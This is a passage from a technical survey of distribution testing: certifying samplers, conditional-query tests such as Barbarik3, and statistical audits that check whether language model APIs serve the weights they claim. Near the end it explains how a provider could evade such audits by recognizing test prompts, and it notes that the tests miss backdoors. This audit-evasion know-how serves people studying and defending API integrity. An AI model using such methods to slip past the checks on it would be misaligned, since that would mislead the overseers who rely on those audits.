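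With L = 1 and a distance bound of 0.05, the cells can be 0.02 wide, so 50 tests are enough. With four input coordinates, and movement measured by the coordinate that changes most, the same accuracy takes 50⁴ (6.25 million) tests. Doubling L to 2 would multiply that number by 16.

Samples cannot establish L for the component, because they can miss a narrow error between two centers. The user must either derive a limit on L from the network's weights or build the component so that its output distribution cannot change faster than a known rate. The user can often calculate L for the reference directly if a formula defines it.

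## Samplers whose outputs have many bits

A component that returns b bits has 2^b possible outputs, so at the √K rate an identity test needs on the order of 2^(b/2)/ε² samples. A dozen characters of text is about 100 bits, for which 2^(b/2) is about 10¹⁵. Drawing that many samples at a million per second takes about 36 years, and a distance bound of ε = 0.1 requires 100 times as many samples.

### Certifying quantum samplers

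Physicists have studied this difficulty directly in quantum samplers, which run a circuit on b quantum bits (qubits) and measure them to get a random string of b bits. In some experiments the circuit is chosen at random from a family that ordinary computers are thought unable to imitate. To show that the device has done something an ordinary computer can't, the experimenters must convince a sceptic that its output distribution is close to the ideal one.

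Hangleiter, Kliesch and colleagues (2018), in *Sample complexity of device-independently certified "quantum supremacy"*, assume the sceptic has a full table of the ideal distribution P and unlimited computing power, so the only limit is the number of samples. They start from Valiant and Valiant's formula for the number of samples needed, ‖P′‖_{2/3}/ε². If no output has probability above p, then P(y)^(2/3) is at least P(y)·p^(−1/3) for every y. Summing over outputs shows that the norm is at least about 1/√p, so the test needs at least about 1/(√p·ε²) samples.

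Random circuits make p very small:

1. In one common family of circuits, the average collision probability is at most 3/2^b.
2. By Markov's inequality, all but a share δ of the circuits have a collision probability of at most 3/(δ·2^b).
3. The largest probability p cannot exceed the square root of the collision probability.
4. The test therefore needs on the order of (δ·2^b)^(1/4)/ε² samples or more.

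For 100 qubits and δ = 0.01, this is about 10 million/ε² samples. The bound in step 1 comes from the usual argument that these circuits are hard to imitate, so the property that supports the hardness claim is also the reason the device takes many samples to certify.

Step 3 is loose for most circuits. In *On Certifying Source Sampling Hardness in Quantum Generative Modeling*, Liu, Placidi and Rinaldi (2026) instead assume that p is at most a constant times b/2^b, which is typical of random circuits. The test then needs at least about 2^(b/2)/√b samples, or 10¹⁴ for 100 qubits. They also point out that a quantum model's good fit to a finite dataset does not show that the model is close in TV to whatever produced the data.

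Certifying a sampler takes many samples when its distribution is flat, even if the distribution is easy to compute. Tossing coins produces uniform 100-bit strings, but certifying a source of such strings takes as many samples as certifying an equally flat distribution that is hard to compute. Sometimes the user can check the final answer instead. Shor's quantum factoring algorithm has an intermediate distribution too flat to certify from samples, but the user can check the factors it returns by multiplying them.

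Another way to reduce the number of samples is to measure the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log P(y) over the component's outputs. Subtracting the entropy of Q gives the KL divergence, which bounds the TV distance. The user does not know Q's entropy, but Hangleiter and colleagues note that the cross-entropy alone gives a bound if Q's entropy is at least as large as P's. A learned component can easily violate this assumption. If P is uniform over 100-bit strings and the component replays a stored list of a trillion of them, the cross-entropy is 100 bits, the same as if Q equaled P, but Q has only about 40 bits of entropy and its TV distance from P is almost 1.

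### Assuming a dependency graph

Testing takes much less work if each bit depends directly on only a few others. A Bayesian network describes such a distribution with a directed graph in which each bit has at most d parents. Given its parents' values, a bit is independent of the earlier bits that are not its parents.

*Testing Bayesian Networks* (Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2016) proves that if the reference and the component output b bits and share a known graph in which each bit has at most d parents, an identity test needs on the order of 2^(d/2)·√b/ε² samples. No test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Learning the distribution takes about 2^d·b/ε² samples. For 100 bits and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, testing takes about 1,000·2^(d/2) samples and learning takes about 10,000·2^d.

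| Parents per bit, d | Identity test | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,400 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 2,800 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 32,000 | 10 million |

Without the graph, the test would need about 10¹⁷ samples.

If no bit has parents, the bits are independent and each sample gives one toss of each of 100 coins. The test estimates Σ_i (q_i − p_i)²/(p_i(1 − p_i)), where p_i and q_i are the probabilities that bit i equals 1 under P and Q. This sum is zero if Q = P and large if the TV distance is large. If bits have parents, the test adds up similar terms for every setting of each bit's parents, weighted by how often that setting occurs. A sample is informative only about the settings that appear in it, so the theorem requires that no setting be too rare under P. It also requires P's conditional probabilities to stay at least about 1/√b away from 0 and 1, which rules out a reference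 in which one bit always copies another.

If the component's graph is unknown, the number of samples needed rises to at least b/ε², even when each bit has at most one parent. The proof uses a uniform reference and a component whose bits are slightly correlated in pairs, where the tester doesn't know the pairing. With 100 bits, the tester has to look for 50 weak correlations among 4,950 possible pairs. If the dependencies in the reference are strong, the tester can avoid most of this sampling by first checking that the component has the same graph.

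A tester can rely on a dependency graph only if something guarantees that the component follows it. For example, a component might output 100 bits, of which the first 99 are fair coin tosses and the last is set so that the number of ones is even. Any 99 of these bits are independent and fair, so a test that looks at a few bits at a time will accept the output as uniform. But the component never produces half of the possible strings, so its TV distance from uniform is 0.5. Sampling cannot practically rule out every hidden rule of this kind, but a developer can do so by building a network that computes each bit only from its permitted parents and fresh random numbers.

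### Asking for a choice between two outputs

The other way to avoid needing exponentially many samples is to sample from chosen subsets of the component's possible outputs. *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a lottery machine that picks a numbered ball. With ordinary draws, testing whether the machine is fair takes a number of draws proportional to the square root of the number of balls. If the inspector can choose a few balls to load for each draw, the number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of balls.

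This works because restricting the component to two outputs lets the tester compare probabilities that are too small to estimate directly. For example, the reference might be uniform over 100-bit strings, and the component might be one of Paninski's tilted components, in which half of the strings are 1.5 times as likely as they should be and the other half are 0.5 times as likely. The tester draws a string y from the reference and a string z from the component, then makes a pair query, which asks the component to sample from only y and z. The probability that y is too unlikely under the component is 1/2, and the probability that z is too likely is 3/4. Both are true in 3/8 of cases, and the component then returns y only 25% of the time instead of 50%.

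With eight such pairs and 150 queries for each, or 1,200 queries in total, both error rates are below 5%. Any test that uses only ordinary samples would need at least 5 × 10¹⁵ of them to reach the same error rates. Eight pairs would not be enough for some bad components, but the number of queries required still does not depend on b.

Chakraborty and colleagues summarize results by Canonne, Ron and Servedio on several kinds of query. Adar, Fischer and Levi review later results in *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model* (2025). The rates below ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

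| What the tester can ask for | Reference | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples | uniform | 2^(b/2)/ε² |
| Samples with some bits fixed | uniform | √b/ε² |
| A choice between two outputs | uniform | 1/ε² |
| A sample from any chosen set | any known P | 1/ε⁴ |

Adar and colleagues also show that queries on arbitrary sets can estimate the TV distance between two unknown distributions. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of b, but it includes a 1/ε⁷ term, which is 10 million at ε = 0.1.

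Pair queries are less powerful when the reference isn't uniform. If y is a million times as likely as z, the component will almost always return y, so the tester learns little about z. With a non-uniform reference, any test that relies on pair queries needs at least about √(b/log b) of them.

### Barbarik3

Researchers have used pair queries to build practical tests for constrained samplers. A constrained sampler takes a set of logical constraints on b bits and a weight for each solution, and returns a random solution with probability proportional to its weight. Exact samplers are slow, so users want to replace them with faster ones that rely on heuristics. Neither kind is usually a neural network, but testing the faster sampler against the exact one is the same problem as testing a learned component that replaces a slow reference.

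Chakraborty and Meel built the first of these tests, Barbarik, in 2019 for uniform references. Meel, Pote and Chakraborty (2020), in *On Testing of Samplers*, extended it to weighted references with Barbarik2. The number of samples Barbarik2 needs grows with the square of the tilt, the largest ratio between the weights of two solutions. In their benchmarks, the tilt reached about 10¹¹, and the guaranteed upper limit on the number of samples then exceeded 10²⁷.

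Pote and Meel (2023), in *On Scalable Testing of Samplers*, remove the dependence on tilt by comparing only outputs that have similar probabilities under the reference. Their test, Barbarik3, needs a reference that can both produce samples and report the probability of any output. It works as follows:

1. Sort the outputs into buckets by reference probability. The first bucket holds those with probability between 1/2 and 1, the next those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on. About b buckets are enough, because all the outputs too rare for them have a negligible total probability under P.
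2. Draw samples from P and Q, look up each one's probability under P and record its bucket. Reject if the two sets of bucket frequencies differ too much.
3. Draw new samples from both, and look for buckets that contain a reference sample y and a component sample z. Within a bucket, P(y) and P(z) differ by at most a factor of two.
4. Make repeated pair queries on y and z. If Q = P, the component behaves like a coin that returns y with probability P(y)/(P(y) + P(z)). Reject if y appears too rarely.
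5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh samples, and accept if no comparison fails.

Step 2 detects a component that produces too many likely outputs or too many unlikely ones. Steps 3 and 4 detect errors inside a bucket, where an output that the component produces too often is more likely to have come from the component, and one that it produces too rarely is more likely to have come from the reference.

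Barbarik3 must accept if the multiplicative distance, the largest value of |Q(y)/P(y) − 1| over all outputs, is at most ε1. It must reject if the TV distance exceeds ε2. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of queries is

√b·log b / ((ε2 − 11.6·ε1)·ε2³) + b/ε2².

The first term in the formula comes from the pair queries and the second from the bucket frequencies. The formula holds only when ε1 is less than ε2/11.6. In the worst case, the number of queries Barbarik2 needs grows like 4^b, so this bound is an exponential improvement.

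### The experiments and what they certify

Pote and Meel tested two samplers, wUnigen3 and wSTS, with ε1 = 0.05, ε2 = 0.9 and an error probability of 0.2. wUnigen3 comes with a proof that its distribution is nearly correct. wSTS is much faster but has no such proof. Each test was limited to 100 million samples and 16 hours.

| Benchmarks | Sampler | Barbarik2 finished | Barbarik3 finished |
|---|---|---|---|
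| 39 artificial problems, 4 to 118 bits | wSTS | 12 | 39 |
| The same 39 problems | wUnigen3 | 5 | 17 |
| 87 problems from practice | wSTS | 16 | 87 |

On the artificial problems, Barbarik3 used about 450 times fewer samples than Barbarik2 for wSTS and 10 times fewer for wUnigen3. It rejected wSTS on all 87 practical problems, using between 30,000 and 190,000 samples each time.

These counts match the number of samples that step 2 draws. For a 50-bit problem, the published formula gives 114,568 samples, and the reported figure is 115,000. So wSTS appears to have failed on its bucket frequencies every time, before the test made any pair queries. With these settings, step 2 rejects when the estimated distance between the bucket frequencies is above 0.07. The 87 rejections are therefore good evidence that wSTS is not an accurate sampler, but they do not show that its TV distance is near 0.9.

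Passing the test would be very little evidence that the component matches the reference. The test is required to reject only when the TV distance exceeds 0.9, so it could pass a component that gives probability 0.91 to an event with probability 0.01 under the reference. Even when the distance exceeds 0.9, the test may wrongly accept 20% of the time.

The promise to accept is also narrow, because it covers only components that give every output a probability within 5% of the reference's. A single output with twice its reference probability breaks this condition, even if that probability is 10⁻³⁰ and the output would never appear in practice. Few trained networks would qualify. As with the chi-square tests for shorter lists, the user gives up assurance that a good component will pass in exchange for a test that takes less work.

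A tighter bound is possible but takes many samples and queries. With ε2 = 0.05, ε1 must be below 0.0043. For a perfect component with 100 bits, a uniform reference and the same error probability, the published constants require about 70 million samples for step 2 and at least 3 billion pair queries. These counts are far below 10¹⁷, but a constrained sampler may need a noticeable fraction of a second for each query.

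### Does the sampler behave the same when its constraints change?

Constrained samplers have no built-in way to choose between two given outputs. The Barbarik tests simulate a pair query by changing the constraints so that y and z are the only solutions for the original bits. The sampler might handle such a simple problem unusually well, so the tests disguise it. Meel and colleagues add 12 new bits and link them to a randomly chosen bit on which y and z differ. The new problem has 8,190 solutions, of which half contain y and half contain z.

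The guarantee then rests on an assumption they call subquery consistency, meaning that the sampler returns y and z in the same ratio on the altered problem as on the original. They know of no way to test this. A heuristic sampler could violate it even if nobody designed it to deceive the test. For example, a random search might get stuck in one region of a large set of solutions, yet choose correctly when there are only two.

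A sampler that is accurate on every set of constraints will pass whether or not the assumption holds, because it is also accurate on the altered problem. The assumption is needed to guarantee that the test rejects bad samplers.

The evidence that samplers behave consistently is indirect. In experiments with a multiplicative limit of 0.1 and a TV bound of 0.8, Barbarik2 accepted wUniGen, which has a proof of accuracy, on all 35 problems that it could handle. On 72 problems, it rejected wSTS 62 times and another heuristic sampler, wQuicksampler, 68 times. These results show that the altered problems often expose bad samplers, but not that the samplers behaved consistently in the 11 cases where Barbarik2 accepted one of the heuristic samplers.

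A neural network usually has no constraints to alter. If it gives the probability of each output, the user can calculate the ratio Q(y)/Q(z) directly and estimate the TV distance from a few thousand samples, as described earlier. If it writes its output one bit at a time, the user can fix the first few bits. But if it returns only complete outputs, the user has to discard samples until y or z appears, which takes about 10³⁰ attempts for 100 bits.

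### Interval queries and smooth references

When the outputs are whole numbers, another useful query restricts the component to an interval. Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning*, use such queries to estimate the probability of a single output y:

1. Start with an interval around y that covers the whole range.
2. Draw a sample from the component within the interval, and shrink the interval so that it reaches only as far from y as the sample did.
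3. Repeat until only y is left, and count the steps.

The method adds a little noise to each number so that the interval can shrink smoothly. The number of steps then has a Poisson distribution with mean ln(1/Q(y)). An output with probability one in a million takes about 14 steps on average, and about 1,400 repetitions are enough to estimate its probability to within roughly 10%. The tester does this for a random set of outputs, then estimates the TV distance as if the component had reported their probabilities.

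The number of queries depends on how sharply the probabilities change from one number to the next, not on the length of the list, so the method also works for infinite lists. For a Poisson reference with mean λ, one version of the test takes on the order of (log λ)² queries, ignoring the accuracy parameters and smaller factors. Like Barbarik3's, this version's guarantee of acceptance covers only samplers within a small multiplicative distance of the reference.

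Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried it on binomial and Poisson samplers with a closeness parameter of 0.01, a total variation distance bound of 0.5 and an error probability of 0.1. They also introduced bugs by changing constants in the code.

| Sampler | Verdict | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial, correct | accept | 46,000 to 51,000 |
| Binomial, with bugs | reject | 38,000 to 9.9 million |
| Poisson, correct | accept | about 1 million |
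| Poisson, with bugs | reject | 1.0 to 7.7 million |
| Poisson, with harmless changes | accept | about 1 million |

In a separate comparison on binomial samplers, a more tolerant version of the test was on average more than 1,000 times faster than CubeProbe, an earlier test whose running time depends on the length of the list.

Ordinary samples would have been more efficient for these references, however. The largest binomial in the table has 89,897 trials, but nearly all of its probability lies on about 1,200 outcomes. A test that groups the other outcomes together and compares the observed frequencies with P needs about 10,000 samples at the same TV bound. Interval queries become worthwhile when the distribution is much wider. For a Poisson reference with mean λ = 10³⁰, whose outputs have about 100 bits, an identity test from samples alone needs on the order of 70 million/ε² samples, while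 (log λ)² is only about 5,000.

The queries also require access to the sampler's code. The programs in these experiments draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and convert it to an output with an increasing function, sometimes followed by a step that discards some outputs. Restricting u to the right range restricts the output to the chosen interval, so the tester does not have to assume that the sampler behaves consistently on an altered problem. A neural network could support the same query if its output increased with a single random input. Most generative networks combine many random inputs, and finding the inputs that lead to a given interval can be as hard as drawing samples until one falls in it.

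## Language models served through an API

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, but most users pay a provider to run the model and use the provider's API, an interface that takes prompts and returns text. The provider may run the published weights unchanged, round them to fewer bits to save memory (quantization), train them further or switch to a cheaper model. The user usually sees only the text. Here the reference P is the published model, which the user can run on a rented machine, and the component Q is whatever the provider serves under that name.

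Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible 50-token completions. An identity test whose sample size grows as √K, where K is the number of possible completions, would need more than 10¹²⁷ samples.

### The model equality test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, apply the MMD two-sample test to text:

1. Fix a list of prompts, a maximum length and the sampling settings.
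2. Draw prompts at random from the list and collect completions from both the reference and the API.
3. Estimate the squared MMD with a string kernel, which scores how similar two texts are. The score is zero for completions of different prompts. For the same prompt, it is the number of positions at which the two completions have the same token.
4. Find the threshold by drawing both samples from the reference many times, or by shuffling the two samples as in other kernel tests. Simulation costs no API fees, while shuffling needs no extra samples but may lose some power.

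This is called the Hamming kernel. For a single prompt, its squared MMD works out as

MMD² = Σ_i Σ_v (P_i(v) − Q_i(v))²,

where P_i(v) and Q_i(v) are the probabilities that token v appears at position i. The test therefore compares how often each token appears at each position and ignores how tokens combine. If the reference writes "red car" or "blue sky" with equal probability and the component writes "red sky" or "blue car", the MMD is zero although the TV distance is 1.

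A universal kernel would detect this difference, given enough samples. The simplest one scores 1 if two completions are identical and 0 otherwise, so the test counts collisions. But long completions almost never collide. If two completions agreed at each of 50 positions with probability ½, independently, they would match in full about once in 10¹⁵ pairs. The Hamming kernel would count about 25 matching positions in every pair. It misses some differences but gives a usable signal from a few hundred samples, which is worthwhile if real changes, such as quantization, alter the frequencies of individual tokens.

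In controlled runs, Gao and colleagues compared full-precision models with quantized and watermarked versions. The prompts were 25 random Wikipedia excerpts in five languages, each 100 characters long, and the completions had up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 completions per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level. It detected 16-bit versions of the 32-bit originals much less often. It also detected further training on computer code more than half the time, although the prompts were unrelated to code.

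### The audit of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, all offering Llama 3 or 3.1 models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, and rejected an endpoint only if it differed significantly from both. This rule keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit, because an endpoint serving either version rarely fails the test against that version, but it also lowers the test's power.

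Eleven endpoints failed, some by a large margin. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed any optimization that changes the output distribution. The most expensive single audit cost $0.93, and all three audits of the cheapest endpoint together cost less than $0.02. These models and deployments are long out of date, so the result is evidence only about 2024.

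The verdicts also depended on the prompts. For the smaller models, the audit added 20 programming problems and 20 general instructions, with completions of up to 250 tokens. Fireworks AI's Llama 3.1 8B endpoint passed on Wikipedia excerpts but failed on both other sets. Passing on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence of passing on another. As with any ordinary test of P = Q, the results did not certify that the 20 endpoints that passed everything matched their reference models.

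Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the test had much lower power to detect 8-bit quantization, also with 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token completions. For smaller models, power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, the test's false-alarm rate. Power was higher for 70-billion-parameter models, but fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the responses came from the quantized version. A provider could therefore avoid detection by using the quantized version for only some requests.

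Failing to detect an 8-bit model may matter little to some users. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Cai and colleagues measured scores of 78.2% for Llama 3 70B and 77.8% for an 8-bit version. But a small difference in one average score does not bound the total variation distance between the two models.

### When honest endpoints differ

The null hypothesis that Q equals P is false even for most honest endpoints. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers and asked for greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so should be deterministic. The outputs never exactly matched those from their own machine. The researchers also point to sizeable MMD distances between deployments of the same model, even at reputable providers, and conclude that such differences can cause the test to flag an honest provider.

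Serving software is one reason the same weights can give different results. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights with the same decoding settings and hardware on several inference engines, the programs that execute a model. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored between 61.9% and 78.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, depending on the engine.

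An exact-equality test with enough samples would flag all of these endpoints. But an auditor shouldn't excuse every difference caused by software, because a user who loses 16.6 percentage points of accuracy has a reason to complain even if the provider runs the right weights. The auditor has to decide before the test which differences are acceptable, and the methods below offer different ways to do so.

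### One response per prompt

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also takes exact equality as the null hypothesis, but sends each prompt to the API only once and draws 100 responses from the local reference. The test scores each response by averaging the log ranks of its tokens, where rank 1 is the reference's most likely next token. If Q = P, the API's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local scores, so its relative position is uniform between 0 and 1. The test rejects equality if these positions, collected over 100 prompts, are not uniform.

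The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the responses had at most 30 tokens. Both methods used 100 API responses, which the MMD test spread over 10 prompts. The table shows the power averaged over shares of substituted responses from none to all. A test that rejects at random 5% of the time scores 0.05.

| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, MMD | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, MMD |
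|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The rank test did better on 4-bit models, but both tests missed nearly all 8-bit substitutions. This agrees with what Cai and colleagues found.

On live endpoints, the two tests mostly agreed, except on Mistral 7B at Hugging Face, which the MMD test rejected every time and the rank test rejected 19% of the time. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a missing space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character by one position. With the space restored, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%. Moving an unmodified model to a different type of graphics processor raised the MMD test's rejection rate to between 8% and 14%, above the nominal 5%.

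The rank test also misses some differences. It pools positions from all prompts, so the positions can still look uniform when scores are too low on half the prompts and too high on the other half. It also uses only one response per prompt, so it cannot detect an endpoint that stores one genuine response to each prompt and always returns it. The model equality test would easily detect this, since its ten completions of a prompt would all be the same.

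### A list of acceptable configurations

Providers also choose settings that change a model's output without changing its weights. The temperature controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens, and penalties reduce repetition. Few providers document these choices. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether an endpoint matches any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the model the provider claims to serve.

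Their method uses the fact that settings usually shift a whole batch of responses, while occasional substitution adds individual responses that the claimed model would be unlikely to write:

1. Run the claimed model over each returned response and add up how surprising its tokens are, minus the amount of surprise expected at each position. Divide the total by its standard deviation.
2. Choose the temperature at which these scores add up to about zero over the batch. This absorbs most of the effect of the provider's settings.
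3. Count the responses that still score above 3.
4. Flag the endpoint if this count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, simulate honest audits under every configuration, find the 95th percentile of the count for each, and take the largest.

The false-alarm rate is then at most about 5% for every configuration on the list. This guarantee doesn't cover endpoints with other settings, so Mei and colleagues checked 26 real endpoints that they had classified as honest. The prompts were WildChat conversations, code and mathematics in English and Chinese. In the table, the audits used 200 requests, and the dishonest provider replaced 10% of responses with those of a closely related model.

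| Claimed model | Longest response | Highest false-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 tokens | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 400 tokens | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 30 tokens | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 400 tokens | 6.9% | 100% |

An audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. When Mei and colleagues set the thresholds of the rank and MMD tests over the same list of configurations, both tests had zero power on the short responses, because a threshold high enough to allow for every honest configuration also allowed for the substitution.

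The test's results depend heavily on what the list includes. When the list left out the penalty settings, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short responses. The list also includes models with 4-bit weights, so the test treats heavy quantization as legitimate, and real endpoints with 4-bit weights passed on short responses. A user who objects to quantization would have to remove those entries and recalibrate the test. The test also misses some substitutes. On long responses, it almost never detected the previous Qwen release served from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the responses replaced.

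### A tolerance instead of a list

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) sets a numerical limit, ε, on acceptable change in behavior. The test scores each response between 0 and 1 for a behavior such as toxicity, then compares the score distributions of two models. The distance between the distributions is the largest difference in the mean of φ(score), where φ ranges over a family of small neural networks with outputs between −q and q, for some q below ½. The null hypothesis is that this distance is at most ε.

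The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each prompt, multiplies it by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b and b′ are the two models' scores. The auditor trains φ only on earlier prompts. If the distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1. The auditor therefore cannot expect to gain, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Rejecting at that point gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the test runs and whenever the auditor looks at the result.

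Richter and colleagues set ε for toxicity to 0.0038, the change they measured in Llama 3 8B when they varied only its sampling settings. With this tolerance, the test detected all five versions of the model that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, using up to 4,000 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. For translation into Spanish and French, they set ε to the change produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translation model in nearly every run after 100 samples.

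Because φ varies by less than 1, the distance between scores is at most the TV distance between the two models' responses, averaged over the prompts. An endpoint that fails at ε therefore has an average TV distance above ε. A pass may mean that the endpoint is close to the reference, that the test did not run long enough, or that the endpoint differs in ways the score does not measure. Richter and colleagues note that the test is not designed to find a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a rare trigger.

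An equivalence test would reverse the null hypothesis but cost more. The earlier method, which runs both maps twice on each of a million random inputs, would need two million API responses. These would cost about $1,100 at the 2024 audit's highest price for 50-token completions, $0.14 per 250. With the Hamming kernel, divided by the length to lie between 0 and 1, the certificate would cover only the token frequencies at each position.

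### Watching an endpoint for changes

An endpoint can change after it passes an audit. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes swapping one model for another from changes within an endpoint that its provider still considers the same model. A user can test for either kind of change by using the endpoint's past behavior as the reference. This also works for closed models, but it cannot reveal that the endpoint served the wrong model from the start.

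Running the model equality test every hour would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method, which uses the log-probabilities that some APIs return with the text for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output and records the log-probabilities. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method averages ten requests from each period and applies a permutation test to the differences between the averages.

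The experiments used 290 altered versions of five small models, some with only one step of further training. The table gives the AUC (the probability that an altered model produces a larger test statistic than an unaltered one, where chance is 0.5) and the cost of a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
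| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality test | 0.670 | $146 |

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. No provider confirmed what had happened, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The method also requires log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could contact on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

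Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, remove this requirement by looking for prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. A model assigns each token a score and makes its probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose an update raises one of two tied scores by 0.05. That token's share of the pair then rises from 50% to 51% at T = 1, but to 99% at T = 0.01. But if one token is clearly ahead, a low temperature makes it appear every time, before and after the update.

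The method finds the ties by sending short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Exact ties should be very rare in theory, but rounding and small fluctuations in computation make them common enough to find. In a survey of 131 commercial endpoints, 78% had at least one such prompt among the 2,000 tried.

The user then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference and three times at every later check. If a tie breaks completely, the new answers are all the same. But three samples from an unbroken tie between two tokens also match 25% of the time, so one prompt is not enough. The experiments averaged the observed TV distance over five prompts. This gave an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year, while the model equality test at temperature zero reached 0.88 for $67.

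In a trial that checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, the method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

These methods are sensitive because they use atypical prompts. At a tied prompt, a tiny change in the weights can move the TV distance from 0 to about 0.5, while responses to ordinary questions hardly change. An alarm shows that something in the model or its software has changed, but it gives almost no information about the average TV distance on the prompts people send. The user still needs to test those prompts to find out whether the change matters.

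### Providers that recognize a test

All these results depend on the provider treating test prompts like any others. A provider that recognizes a fixed Wikipedia excerpt or a request for one token after "x" could send it to the genuine model and answer other prompts with a cheaper one. Random prompts from real conversations are harder to recognize, which is one reason Zhu and colleagues use them. But like any random sample, they can miss rare cases. If a topic makes up 0.5% of conversations, there is a 37% chance that none of 200 random prompts will cover it.

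*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs" and reports one that advertised GPT-5 at the official price, though its responses carried the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Closed models like GPT-5 have no published weights for an auditor to run. *KBF* (2026) instead takes its reference fingerprints from a fixed provider's endpoint, so the auditor has to trust that endpoint.

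If the provider cooperates, hardware can replace part of the statistical test. Cai and colleagues describe processors with a protected area that can prove to a user which weights and software are running inside it. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, using the protected area reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3%. The user then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and still needs to know how much the approved software itself changes the output distribution.

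## The distance between two engines running the same language model

Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, ran identical weights on two widely used inference engines, vLLM and SGLang. They estimated the total variation (TV) distance between the engines instead of testing whether it was zero. For texts of 500 tokens, the estimate was 0.586.

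P stands for vLLM and Q for SGLang, and neither engine is a trusted reference. Here ε is the largest error allowed in the estimate, not a distance bound. Comparing the estimate with a threshold turns the method into a tolerant test.

### Scoring one text at a time

The estimator draws half of its texts from each engine and gives each text y the score

|P(y) − Q(y)| / (P(y) + Q(y)).

The average score is the total variation (TV) distance. A text y appears with probability (P(y) + Q(y))/2, and multiplying this by the text's score gives ½|P(y) − Q(y)|, which adds up to the TV distance over all texts.

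Suppose two models, P and Q, generate texts of two tokens. Under P, the first token is "light" with probability 0.5, and "rain" follows "light" with probability 0.8. Under Q, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. After "heavy", "rain" and "snow" each have probability 0.5 under both models.

| Text | P | Q | Share of draws | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light rain | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.024 |
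| light snow | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.286 |
| heavy rain | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| heavy snow | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

Weighting the scores by the share of draws gives 0.10, which is the TV distance.

Every score lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality 738 texts are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, however long the texts are. Their length affects only how much computation it takes to find P(y) and Q(y) for each text.

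### What each kind of access costs

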